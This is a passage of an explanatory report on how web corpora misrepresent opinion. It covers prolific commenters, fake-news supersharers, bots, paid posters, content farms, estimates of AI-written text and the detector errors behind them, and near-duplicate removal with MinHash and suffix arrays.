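TU Dresden's *New Paper* (2025), an announcement from one researcher's university, states that the civility reminders unexpectedly increased toxicity. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Inequalities in online discourse* reports that they had little effect. This is closer to the published paper, in which Oswald and colleagues found no effect on either inequality or toxicity. Their estimate was very uncertain because there were only two groups per condition and similar groups can develop quite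 differently. The comments were also mild to begin with, averaging 0.11 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, so there was little toxicity for a reminder to reduce.

A larger study on Facebook suggests that disagreeing with a post can prompt people to write. For *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) advertised posts about racial justice to about 135,000 American users. People in conservative areas commented more often than people in progressive areas but left fewer likes and other one-click reactions, and their comments were overwhelmingly negative. Supporters seem to have tended to click a reaction while opponents tended to write, so a corpus of the comments would leave out the clicks that expressed support.

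Objections also drew more activity. Donati and Song showed some of the same posts to roughly a million new users, with different comments already in place. Posts with opposing comments received about 43% more comments, reactions and shares than posts with no comments, while supportive comments made little difference. A few early objectors can therefore increase how much text a post attracts, though the experiment did not establish which side the additional comments took.

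### Personal attacks and false news

Most personal attacks on Wikipedia come from a large number of users rather than a few malicious ones. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) found this in *Ex Machina* by training a classifier on over 100,000 comments that people had labelled, then applying it to 63 million more. According to Vice, more than 9,000 people who each made fewer than five abusive comments in a year were responsible for almost 80% of the abuse, while 34 users made nearly 10% of it.

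The attackers were also not especially prolific editors. In a summary reposted by downes.ca, the researchers attribute half of all attacks to people who make fewer than five edits a year, and a third to registered users with more than 100. Vice reports that comments by unregistered contributors were six times as likely to contain an attack. If most unregistered contributors comment only occasionally, more active contributors on Wikipedia are less hostile per comment, the reverse of Naver. Attacks would then make up a smaller share of all comments than of the average contributor's comments. One possible reason is that Wikipedia blocks persistent abusers, so few of them stay long enough to become prolific.

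Other evidence also goes against the idea that heavy writers are generally hostile. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), which examines a social network of AI agents, cites work by Saveski and colleagues on human users, which found that most toxic content likewise came from many moderately toxic people. In *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates*, Wang, Abdellatif and colleagues (2026) compared Truth Social, the network that Donald Trump founded, with three conservative subreddits. The Truth Social users in their main dataset averaged 177 posts over eight months and the Reddit users fewer than eight posts, yet toxicity was higher on Reddit. The difference in volume is partly because the data include Truth Social users' wider timelines but only what Reddit users wrote in those three subreddits.

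Fake news sharing is far more concentrated among a few people than personal attacks are. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) followed 664,391 registered American voters from August to November 2020. It counted links to fake news sites, which present themselves as news outlets but lack editorial standards. A group of 2,107 "supersharers", 0.3% of the panel, posted 80% of these links. Fake news made up 7% of the panel's political links on an average day, and without the supersharers it would have made up roughly 2% or less.

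The supersharers' average age was 58, 59% were women and 64% were registered Republicans. At most about 7% of the accounts looked automated, and the rest seem to have posted by hand. Three-quarters of the average supersharer's tweets were retweets, so their share of a corpus depends heavily on whether its makers keep retweets.

Baribi-Bartov and colleagues selected the supersharers for how much fake news they shared, so the group is extreme by design. Comparing them with heavy sharers of political news in general is more informative. The 11,199 people (1.7% of the panel) who accounted for 80% of the political links averaged 5 such links a day, about 2% of them to fake news sites. The supersharers averaged 15.9 a day, about 18% of them to fake news sites. Sharing a lot of political news therefore does not necessarily go with sharing false news, but the most extreme sharers differ sharply from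 other heavy users. They may also differ in tone. In *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024) found that the biggest spreaders use more toxic language than typical sharers of misinformation.

### How many people do readers imagine?

Readers of social media, like users of a corpus, see text and have to guess how many people wrote it. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) tested how well readers do this. Participants read about an earlier study of Reddit and estimated what percentage of active accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment in 18 months. Their average guess was 38%, about twelve times the real figure of 3.1%. They were much closer on the volume of text, guessing that these accounts wrote 38% of everything on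 Reddit, when the true figure was 33%.

Participants also overestimated how many Facebook users had shared false news. They thought 47% had done so, when only 8.5% had. They thought 37% had shared ten or more false articles, when fewer than 0.5% had.

How far people overestimate the share of toxic accounts on Reddit depends on what counts as severely toxic. The 3.1% comes from a strict threshold, which counts a comment only if the classifier predicts that nine out of ten people would call it severely toxic. At five out of ten, 33% of accounts qualify. The average guess across all three surveys was 41%, so the overestimate falls from 38 points to eight. Lee and colleagues also checked whether participants had misunderstood the strict definition. In a second survey, participants were good at picking out which of 20 comments the classifier had flagged, but 177 of the 185 still overestimated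 the number of accounts.

People overestimate the size of small groups in general, including ones they never encounter online, and this might explain most of their error in guessing the number of toxic users. If the error came from judging that number by the amount of toxic text they see, people who spend more time on Reddit would probably guess differently from people who spend less. Lee and colleagues found no such association, although a sample of 295 could miss a modest one.

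In the Reddit figures, the 3.1% of accounts that had ever posted a toxic comment wrote a third of the content. This is partly because people who write more have more chances to post a toxic comment. If every comment had a one in 1,000 chance of being toxic, regardless of who wrote it, someone who wrote 10 comments would have a 1% chance of ending up in the toxic group, and someone who wrote 2,000 would have an 86% chance. To find out whether heavy writers are different, one has to compare rates per comment, as Kim and Noh did.

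### Heavy writers also write most of the good text

The most prolific commenters write most of the civil comments as well as most of the hateful ones. In Kim and Noh's samples, the top 1% wrote 73% of the hateful comments, 67% of the uncivil ones and 65% of the civil ones. They write most of the hateful comments mainly because they comment so often, though their comments are also modestly more likely to be hateful. Dropping them from the archive would remove half of all comments but, by the estimates above, lower the hateful share by only two or three percentage points.

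Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper studied the quality of almost 8 million film reviews that 889,176 people had posted on Amazon between 1997 and 2012. They counted a review as good if at least one reader had marked it as helpful. By this standard, 64% of the reviews were good, and two-thirds of the reviewers had written at least one good review. But 2.5% of reviewers wrote half of the good reviews, and all of them were among the 4% who wrote half of all the reviews.

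Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper conclude that quality is only weakly related to activity, and that prolific reviewers produce more good reviews mainly because they write more reviews. A review needed only one vote to count as good, and a review that more people read has more chances to get one, so well-known reviewers may look better than they are. A second measure that doesn't depend on votes, the entropy of a reviewer's text (roughly, how varied and unpredictable the wording is), had a correlation of only 0.32 with activity.

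### Which topics are most affected?

The bias should be largest where a few people write most of the text and differ widely from those who write little. On Naver, politics ranks highest on both measures. Krupnikov and Ryan, cited in *Personal Narratives Empower Politically Disinclined Individuals to Engage in Political Discussions* (2025), likewise found that a small, deeply involved minority dominates political discussion online.

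Within politics, the risk is probably greatest for subjects that provoke people. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that in the Reddit experiment, the war between Israel and Gaza produced the most toxic discussion, followed by gender issues, prostitution and gun control, while discussions of the economy and the climate were calmer. If toxicity keeps people from writing their first comment, the differences between people who comment and people who stay silent should be largest on the most toxic subjects, though toxicity alone doesn't prove that a topic's heavy writers are unusual.

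The bias is likely to be smaller for technology, science and lifestyle. On Naver, comments on these topics were less concentrated among a few users than comments on politics, and the hostility gap was narrower. The Amazon results suggest that the bias is also smaller for the quality of film reviews, but Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper did not compare opinions of the films.

The direction of the bias is harder to predict than its size. Comments on a post in favour of racial justice came disproportionately from places where people tend to oppose it, and comments on a post against it might well come disproportionately from places where people tend to support it. A corpus that contained only one of those pages would misrepresent both sides.

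## How much web text comes from bots, paid posters and AI?

Nearly all the heavy writers in the previous section typed their own posts. Much other web text is less closely tied to anyone's opinion, because a program posts it, an employer pays for it, or a language model writes it for someone who may never read it. A corpus search counts this text the same way it counts a sincere comment. To interpret the count, we need to know how many people are behind the text and whether they hold the views in it.

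### Social bots

A social bot is a program that runs an account on a social network. Published estimates of how common bots are vary widely and cover different samples. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, estimated that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. *Unraveling the Use of Disinformation Hashtags by Social Bots* attributes 14.8% of 107,173 posts on contested Covid topics in 2020 to likely bots. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* classifies 44,121 of 93,499 accounts (about 47%) in a sample of Twitter activism as bots.

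Activist topics may attract bots, so the 47% doesn't extend to Twitter as a whole. The figure also depends on the cut-off for counting an account as a bot. The researchers relied partly on a tool that scores how automated an account looks, with a cut-off of 0.65, and they acknowledge that any single cut-off is a simplification because many accounts are only partly automated.

*Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026) uses Twitter data with labels for bots and humans. Bots wrote 52% of the posts and were 43% of the accounts, though the 43% may only reflect how the dataset was assembled. Bots averaged 305 tweets each, about a third more than the human average of 231 but far less than the top commenters on Naver, who wrote more than 2,000 comments each. The number of accounts per operator causes a bigger distortion. Someone who ran 1,000 average bots would publish 305,000 tweets under 1,000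 names.

Some bots do post enormous amounts. In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) studied 3,389 Reddit bots that users had identified by replying "good bot" or "bad bot". They left AutoModerator, Reddit's official moderation program, out of most of their analyses because it was so active. It has posted more than 600 million comments since July 2015, more than twice as many as in the whole Naver archive.

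Each forum's moderators configure AutoModerator, so thousands of people may have contributed to its comments. Those comments mostly concern the forum's own rules, so they raise the comment count without adding views on the topic. Researchers can easily remove them because they all come from one well-known account.

The number of other active bots on Reddit has fallen since early 2022. This doesn't show that covert bots are declining, because Sun and colleagues counted only accounts with at least ten votes from users. A bot that passes for a person may never get ten votes, and one that users expose may disappear before it gets them.

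### Paid commenters

Paid commenters are real people, but they post the message of whoever pays them. The best-known case is the Chinese government's "50c party", the nickname for people who post on its behalf under false names. Observers had long suspected the government of hiring as many as 2 million people for this. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, estimated that it posted about 448 million fabricated comments a year.

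If both figures were right, each person would have written about 224 comments a year, or four to five a week. None of them would stand out as a heavy writer. Someone counting authors would find up to 2 million moderately active people, even though the comments all carried one employer's message.

King and colleagues also found that the paid posts avoided arguing with the government's critics, although many academics and most journalists had claimed the opposite. The posts that other users accused of being 50c mostly argued the government's side, so a researcher who removed the accused posts would probably remove the wrong ones. Paid posts can also shrink criticism's share of the text without answering any of it. If 10% of 1,000 posts are critical and someone adds 1,000 cheerful posts on other subjects, the critical share drops to 5%.

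### Search spam and content farms

Search spam consists of pages made to rank well in search results or to raise the ranking of other pages. Content farms publish large amounts of cheap text for advertising revenue. Both existed before language models, which have made them much cheaper to run.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) estimates that at least 20.9% of the sites Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 had mostly machine-written prose. The method runs a detector on 15 pages from each site and classifies the site from the pattern of scores, which is more reliable than judging any single page.

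Many of these sites share an owner. Among machine-written sites with an account at Google's advertising service AdSense, 17.3% shared the account with another site in the study, compared with 8.8% of other sites. The largest group sharing an account had 18 sites and over 290,000 posts. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and attributed all its articles to one fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait. A researcher counting authors would therefore count this one business as 18 prolific people.

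Another group of 32 sites ran on identical code and carried no advertisements. Their articles linked to other websites, whose owners had paid a Russian link-selling network to improve their search rankings. Such an article can earn money even if nobody reads it, so its existence isn't evidence that anyone cares about its subject.

A site's age does not reliably show who writes it. CGS.org belonged to a nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, in 1997 and later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Employeebenefitscenter.net kept the same author's name and topics, but its later posts became shorter and more formulaic. Sites that switched to machine-written text also seem to have published faster. The Internet Archive captured a median of 2.3 times as many new pages from them after ChatGPT's release as before it, compared with 0.7 times as many from other sites.

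### Machine translation and bot-written articles

Translation software can turn one person's article into text in a dozen languages. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, matched sentences with their translations in web crawls from December 2017 to February 2020. They found 6.4 billion unique sentences in 90 languages, and 57.1% of these belonged to sets of translations in three or more languages. The more languages a set covered, the worse the translations were, which suggests that software had produced them.

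This affects small languages most. In the ten languages with the least text, a translated sentence appeared in 8.6 languages on average, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. Widely translated sentences were also more likely to be conversation and opinion. Thompson and colleagues looked up 100 of these and found that most came from low-quality English articles on subjects such as deciding to be happy or six tips for new boat owners. They concluded that publishers had probably translated such articles in bulk for advertising revenue. Text that looks like the advice and opinions of a small language's speakers may therefore come from a few publishers who don't speak it.

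Lsjbot, a program by the Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson, created most of the roughly six million articles on the Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, by filling in sentence templates from databases. These articles contain little opinion, but their number is almost useless for estimating how many Cebuano speakers write for Wikipedia.

### How much do language models write?

Three widely cited estimates from 2026 put the share of AI-written text at 10%, 35% and 50%. They differ mostly because the studies counted different things.

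For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on 10,000 random English pages from Common Crawl's July 2026 archive. It found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of them. Many pages in the archive are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Among pages dated after its release, the share was 35%.

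Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at new material. They sampled addresses from the Internet Archive for August 2022 to May 2025, took the earliest saved copy of each page, and ran a detector on its longest paragraph if that paragraph had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, about 35% of new English-language websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted.

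The highest figure comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite. The firm ran three AI detectors on 55,400 English Common Crawl articles with publication dates and averaged the results. The share that was primarily AI-generated reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

| Study | What it counts | Period | Detector | AI share |
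|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
| The same study | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Open Pangram | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites | Mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and listicles | Early 2025 to early 2026 | Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | About 50% |

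The two Pew figures are consistent if about a quarter of the archive is recent. Let $r$ be the fraction of pages published since ChatGPT's release, and suppose the detector flags 35% of these pages and mistakenly flags 1% of older ones. Then $0.35r + 0.01(1-r) = 0.10$, which gives $r = 0.26$.

That calculation assumes that dated pages are typical of recent pages, and they probably aren't. According to the Pew Research Center's account of its methods, only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and these are not a random subset. The 35% therefore rests on at most 1,500 pages. Blogging and news software often adds a date automatically and also makes it easy to publish AI-written articles in bulk, while shop listings and business pages often have no date. If half of the archive were recent, the AI share among recent pages would be only 19%. More than a quarter of the archive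 may well be recent, since a third of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl were at addresses it had never visited before (although a new address can hold old text).

Differences in method can also explain the gap between 35% of new websites and 50% of new articles. Graphite included only articles and listicles, which are natural things to ask a chatbot for. Dolezal and colleagues took one address per site, so a content farm with 26,000 posts counted once, whereas in a sample of articles it counts in proportion to how much Common Crawl collected from it. If AI-written sites published twice as many articles as other sites, 35% of sites would produce 52% of the articles.

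In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives. After correcting for AI detectors' mistakes, they estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. For English-language pages, the estimate was 32.8%, more than three times Pew's, although Pew used the same free detector and the same archive a month earlier.

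### What detectors get wrong

A detector can flag a human-written page (a false positive) or miss an AI-written one. Let $p$ be the true AI share, $s$ the fraction of AI pages that the detector catches, and $e$ the fraction of human pages that it flags by mistake. The share of pages that it flags is $f = ps + (1-p)e$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{f - e}{s - e}$$

Visokay and colleagues fitted a more complex model, in which the error rates vary with the language and type of page. To find $e$, they ran their detectors on pages from before 2022, when almost nobody used language models to write for the web. Open Pangram, a free detector trained on labelled examples, flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, although they had set it to flag only 1% of human texts in a benchmark. These mistakes clustered within websites, which suggests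 that page templates triggered them. Open Pangram caught 72% of the texts in a benchmark of AI-written English.

With those two rates for English, an uncorrected count is too high when the true share is below about 14% and too low when it is above that. Early estimates therefore tend to be too high, and recent ones based on free detectors tend to be too low.

This accounts for part of the gap with Pew. Bestvater and colleagues used a different threshold, which flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If their detector also caught 72% of AI pages, the corrected share would be (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01), or about 13%. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which kept 58% of the pages in the archives. If all the AI pages were among those kept, their share would rise to about 22%. Visokay and colleagues' own figure for all pages with English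 text, including those that mix languages, works out at about 28%. Some of the remaining six-point gap may come from menus and other boilerplate that dilute the signs of AI in the text Pew tested.

Commercial detectors do better. A newer paid version of Pangram flagged only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022. Graphite reports that the three detectors it used wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT and on average missed fewer than 2% of AI-written ones. But Graphite generated the AI-written articles itself and did not test AI drafts that a person had rewritten. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* points out that many articles mix human and AI work, so no single percentage describes them well.

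Free detectors are also failing to keep up with newer models. He and Govindan's method relied on Binoculars, which looks for unusually predictable text. The method worked on sites from the website builder Wix in 2025, but after Wix changed its product in September 2026, it identified none of 67 new sites. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector recognised all the new Wix sites, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

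### Is the share still growing?

Graphite's figure has been flat for over a year, but Visokay and colleagues found that the AI-written share of all pages has grown faster since early 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 between early 2023 and early 2025. Both trends are possible because, if half of all new articles are AI-written, the archive's overall share keeps rising as they accumulate. That alone would not make the rise accelerate, so AI text has probably also been spreading to other kinds of pages. He and Govindan found many small businesses, such as plumbers and clinics, among the machine-written sites.

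Graphite suggests that growth stopped because AI-written articles do poorly in search results. They don't do poorly on every search engine. When He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, machine-written sites ranked almost as high as others, and at least one appeared in the top ten results for 44% of the searches.

The growth has been uneven. In August 2026, AI text was on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites but only 11.6% of pages from the few hundred most central ones. It was on 29.5% of .com pages but only about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. A corpus that favours well-known websites will therefore contain less AI text.

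For training language models, AI text's share of tokens matters more than its share of pages, and is probably higher. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 30.2% of pages with at least 300 words and 15.2% of those with fewer than 150, though detectors work less well on short texts, which may exaggerate the difference. None of these estimates covers most of social media. Many posts are too short for a detector, and most large platforms are closed to Common Crawl.

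### How AI text changes the content of a corpus

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common fears about AI text. For each fear, they measured a property of the pages every month and checked whether it rose or fell with the amount of AI text. They surveyed 853 Americans and found that a majority shared every one of these fears.

The evidence supported two of the fears. The average similarity in meaning between AI-written pages was 0.070, a third higher than the 0.053 for other pages, though both values are low on a scale where identical texts score 1. The AI-written pages were also much more positive in tone, with an average positivity score of 0.70 compared with 0.34 for the rest.

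The difference in tone could easily mislead someone who uses web text to track public mood. If 35% of new pages are AI-written and nothing else changes, the average positivity score rises from 0.34 to 0.47 even though people are no happier.

The researchers did not find the expected rise in false claims. A language model extracted up to five factual claims from each page, and 50 people checked them against reliable sources. The rate of false claims had a correlation of −0.19 with the amount of AI text, which is indistinguishable from zero. Writing style also did not become significantly more uniform, although 83% of those surveyed thought it had.

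The study could easily have missed modest effects where it found none, because with only 33 months of data, a correlation has to be above about 0.34 to be statistically significant. Monthly correlations also can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed over the same period. The findings on similarity and tone are more convincing because Dolezal and colleagues also compared AI-written pages directly with other pages.

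### Whose view does an AI-written page carry?

The operator of the 18 content sites has published over 290,000 posts but probably has no opinion on most of what they cover, and may never have read them. Someone chose the topics and wrote the instructions, and the model generated the text. The posts clearly don't represent 290,000 opinions, and even counting them as one isn't quite right, because the views in them may not be the operator's.

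In the opposite case, many people each publish a little text from the same model. If they tell the model what they think, the text expresses their views in the model's wording. If they only name a subject, the views may come from the model, and indirectly from its training text.

The town of 1,000 people from the first section shows how much this could matter. A model that learns from its posts reproduces the text share of 74.8%, although only 30% of residents support the proposal. Suppose each of the 900 silent residents now asks the model for a post about the proposal and publishes it unread. About 673 of the new posts would support the proposal, although only 272 of the people who published them do. The writer share would jump from 28% to 70%. A few heavy writers' views would now appear under hundreds of ordinary names, and counting each person once would no longer correct for it. (Real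 assistants go through further training after pretraining, so their defaults can differ from the text share.)

A shared model also makes people's posts less independent. If $m$ people each publish one post, and the views in any two posts have a correlation of $r$, the effective number of authors is

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

With 1,000 people and a correlation of only 0.05, this comes to about 20. Adding another 9,000 people who use the same model barely changes the result, because it can never exceed $1/r$. Nobody has measured $r$ for AI-written web pages, and the similarity scores above are not a substitute, since two pages can cover the same subject and disagree about it. $r$ should be close to zero where people dictate their own opinions and much higher where they accept whatever the model writes, but a reader usually can't tell from the page which they did.

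## How much web text is copied, and how are copies found?

Text that one person sincerely wrote can also appear in a corpus many times, because other sites copy it or crawlers save the same page again. This is normal in raw web data. The developers of two recent language models discarded about three-quarters or more of the pages that had passed their other filters, because those pages repeated others.

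### Where copies come from

Repeated crawling is probably the largest cause of repeated text. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) combined 26 crawls of German academic websites made between 2012 and 2025. After very short texts were dropped, 786 million remained, of which only 111 million were distinct and the other 86% were exact repeats. Distinct texts appeared seven times on average, but 68% of them appeared in only one crawl. Pooling crawls therefore gives extra weight to pages that stay online unchanged, whoever wrote them. Some repeats arise within a single crawl, when the crawler returns to a page or several addresses lead to the same text.

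If the owner edits a page between crawls, the corpus gains a near-copy instead of an exact copy. In *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open language model, the K2 Team found that small groups of near-copies were typically versions of one page, such as a staff list, that someone had updated over the years. Groups of 1,000 or more usually contained disclaimers, terms and conditions, and similar boilerplate that companies reuse.

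Templates are fixed texts with a few blanks to fill in. *SEDD* (Son, Kim and Lee, 2025) shows two stock-market articles, one about a medical company and one about a maker of household goods, that open with the same sentences about why profit margins matter. Several websites may host the same public documents, and news outlets reprint agency reports, press releases and articles from sister papers. Some writers copy only a passage, such as a quotation in a blog post or a block of code from a tutorial.

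These copies are not equally useful for counting people. Another crawl of a page is no evidence that anyone else agrees with it. A reprinted column at least shows that an editor chose to run it, and someone who pastes a quotation into a post may well endorse it. Text-matching software can't distinguish these cases.

### What early studies of C4 found

C4, one of the first large open corpora for language models, contains 365 million English pages from a single Common Crawl archive of April 2019. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that patents.google.com supplied more of C4's text than any other website, and that patents.com was also in the top ten. Up to about a tenth of the Google patents may be machine translations, because they come from patent offices that require a language other than English.

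Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched C4 and three other corpora for copies. The makers of C4 had already removed repeated paragraphs, and the makers of RealNews, a corpus of news articles, had dropped any article whose first 100 characters matched another's. Many copies had survived:

| Corpus | Documents with a near-duplicate | Tokens in passages of 50 or more that occur elsewhere |
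|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| English Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% |

One 61-word passage, which encourages readers to try a page's design ideas at their own wedding, appeared 61,036 times in C4. Most duplicate clusters contained only two pages, but 280 had more than 5,000, and the largest had 250,933. Many of the duplicates were computer-generated, such as flight advertisements that differed only in the airports, countries and months.

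In the news corpora, many near-duplicates were the same article on several sites. Two copies of one story differed only in that one began with the name of a town and the other with the initials of the Associated Press, so a check of the first 100 characters would miss the match.

These percentages understate how much web text is copied, because Lee and colleagues measured text that had already been cleaned once. C4 also comes from a single crawl, so it has no repeats from other months.

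### How software finds near-copies

Exact copies are easy to find with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short number. Identical texts always get the same number and different texts almost never do, so a program only has to look for repeated numbers. But changing a single character almost always changes the number, so this method misses a copy that differs only in its date.

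To find near-copies, a program has to measure how similar two texts are. It first breaks each text into *shingles*, which are overlapping runs of, say, five words. "The council approved the new bridge plan on Monday" has nine words and so five shingles, starting with "the council approved the new". The *Jaccard similarity* of two documents with shingle sets $A$ and $B$ is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number of different shingles in the two together:

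$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If a second version of the sentence ends with "Tuesday" instead of "Monday", the two versions share four of six distinct shingles, and the similarity is 0.67. If the only change is from "new" to "revised", the similarity is 0, because all five shingles in each version contain the changed word. In a longer text, one changed word affects at most five shingles out of hundreds.

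Ten billion pages form 5 × 10¹⁹ pairs, so comparing every pair would take about 1,600 years at a billion comparisons per second. Developers instead use *MinHash*, which replaces each document with a short list of numbers.

MinHash uses a hash function to give every shingle a number. The numbers are effectively random, but the same shingle always gets the same one. The program keeps only the smallest number in each document. Among all the different shingles in two documents, each is equally likely to have the smallest number. The documents' minimums match if that shingle occurs in both and differ otherwise. The chance of a match is therefore the number of shared shingles divided by the total number of different shingles, which is the Jaccard similarity.

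The program repeats this with many hash functions, and the list of minimums is the document's *signature*. The fraction of positions at which two signatures agree estimates the similarity of the documents. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a corpus of Somali web pages, gives the standard error of this estimate as $\sqrt{J(1-J)/k}$, where $J$ is the true similarity and $k$ is the number of hash functions. With 64 functions and a true similarity of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.06.

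Comparing every pair of signatures would still take too long, so the last step, *locality-sensitive hashing*, picks out the pairs worth considering. For *FineWeb2*, a corpus covering more than 1,000 languages, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) used 112 hash functions and divided each signature into 14 buckets of 8 numbers. Two documents match if all 8 numbers agree in at least one bucket. To find matches, a program only has to look up which documents have the same contents in a bucket.

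If two documents have similarity $s$, the chance that all 8 numbers in a given bucket agree is $s^8$. The chance that at least one of the 14 buckets agrees is then

$$P(\text{match}) = 1 - (1 - s^8)^{14}$$

The number and size of the buckets determine what counts as a copy. *SomaliWeb v1* used 16 buckets of 4 numbers, and Lee and colleagues used 450 buckets of 20. The table also shows how much text two equally long documents share at each level of similarity, measured in shingles.

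| Similarity | Text in common | 14 buckets of 8 | 16 buckets of 4 | 450 buckets of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 5% | 64% | under 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 21% | 89% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 82% | 56% | 99% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 89% | 92% | over 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With FineWeb2's setting, two pages that share two-thirds of their text will almost always count as different, but two that share nearly nine-tenths will usually count as copies. The looser Somali setting would produce many false matches, so the Somali team then calculated the similarity of matched pairs exactly and counted only those with a similarity of at least 0.8 as copies. They then removed 10.6% of their 1.08 million documents.

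Finally, the program links every matching pair and treats all documents connected by links, directly or through others, as one duplicate cluster. Most developers keep one document from each cluster. Penedo and colleagues also recorded how many documents each cluster had contained. They compared documents only within the same language, so they never matched an article with its translation.

### How much do recent corpora lose?

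*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI prepared web text for an open language model. The institute pooled 104 Common Crawl archives and filtered out spam, non-English text and other unwanted pages, which left 38.7 billion documents. Exact hashing removed 67% of these, and MinHash then removed 23% of the rest, leaving 9.8 billion.

Over the whole process, the K2 Team removed more than 80% of its documents and Olmo's developers removed 75%. Exact matching removed less than a fifth of K2's 48.8 billion documents, but it was a local step, and MinHash did most of the removal afterwards. Only about 6.4 billion web documents remained at the end. The share of "exact copies" in each report depends mainly on how the developers divided the work between steps.

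The 23% figure for near-copies in Olmo 3 is probably too low, because the developers ran MinHash separately on 32 parts of the corpus. If they assigned documents to parts at random, two near-copies would be in the same part only one time in 32. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2026) ran MinHash across all of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and cut it from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion. FineWeb-Edu was selected from the original FineWeb, whose makers had removed near-copies only within each crawl, so most of the removed text was probably the same pages saved in different months.

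Small samples make copying harder to detect in the same way. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) reports that MinHash removed 22.4% of a corpus of 5.8 million Armenian documents, much of it news. In a random 1% sample of those documents, the same method found duplicates for only 0.8%, because most of the matching copies were outside the sample. A researcher who checks a few thousand pages may therefore find almost no duplicates even when the full corpus contains many.

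The amount of copying also varies by source. The Armenian corpus's developers applied the same method to Russian documents from the same crawler and removed only 0.9%. They attribute the difference to Armenian news outlets, which seems plausible if the Russian collection was not much smaller. Olmo 3's developers removed only 2.3% of a collection of academic PDFs, but they had already made sure each file was unique.

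### Repeated passages in otherwise different pages

Removing duplicate documents leaves a lot of repeated text. Suppose two 1,000-word pages on one website share a 300-word template and are otherwise different. Their similarity is about 300 / 1,700, or 0.18, and FineWeb2's setting would match them about once in 76,000 cases, so both copies of the template stay. If the site has 10,000 such pages, the template stays 10,000 times.

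Lowering the similarity threshold isn't a good solution. The threshold would have to fall below 0.18 to catch these two pages, and removing one of them would also delete 700 words that appear nowhere else.

Wang and colleagues measured how much repetition remains after near-duplicate documents are removed from a whole corpus. They split the remaining documents into lines, and separately into sentences, and counted how often each piece occurred. They ignored differences in numbers, so the same notice with a different date or price counted as a repeat.

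| Times a piece of text occurs | Share of text, by lines | Share of text, by sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 54.2% | 42.9% |
| 2 to 4 times | 21.8% | 23.9% |
| 5 to 20 times | 12.9% | 16.5% |
| More than 20 times | 11.1% | 16.7% |

More than half of the remaining sentences were therefore in pieces that occurred at least twice. The most frequent pieces the researchers inspected were mainly menus, copyright notices, advertisements and automatic messages. Pieces that occurred only a few times were more varied and included quotations, reposted paragraphs and passages from different versions of a text. Some repeats are not copies, because short phrases can also recur by chance.

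The usual tool for finding repeated passages is a *suffix array*. A program joins all the documents into one long text and sorts every starting point alphabetically by the text that follows it. This puts all copies of a passage next to each other in the sorted list, so the program can find all the repeats in a single pass. Unlike a method that compares whole lines, it finds repeats wherever they begin and end.

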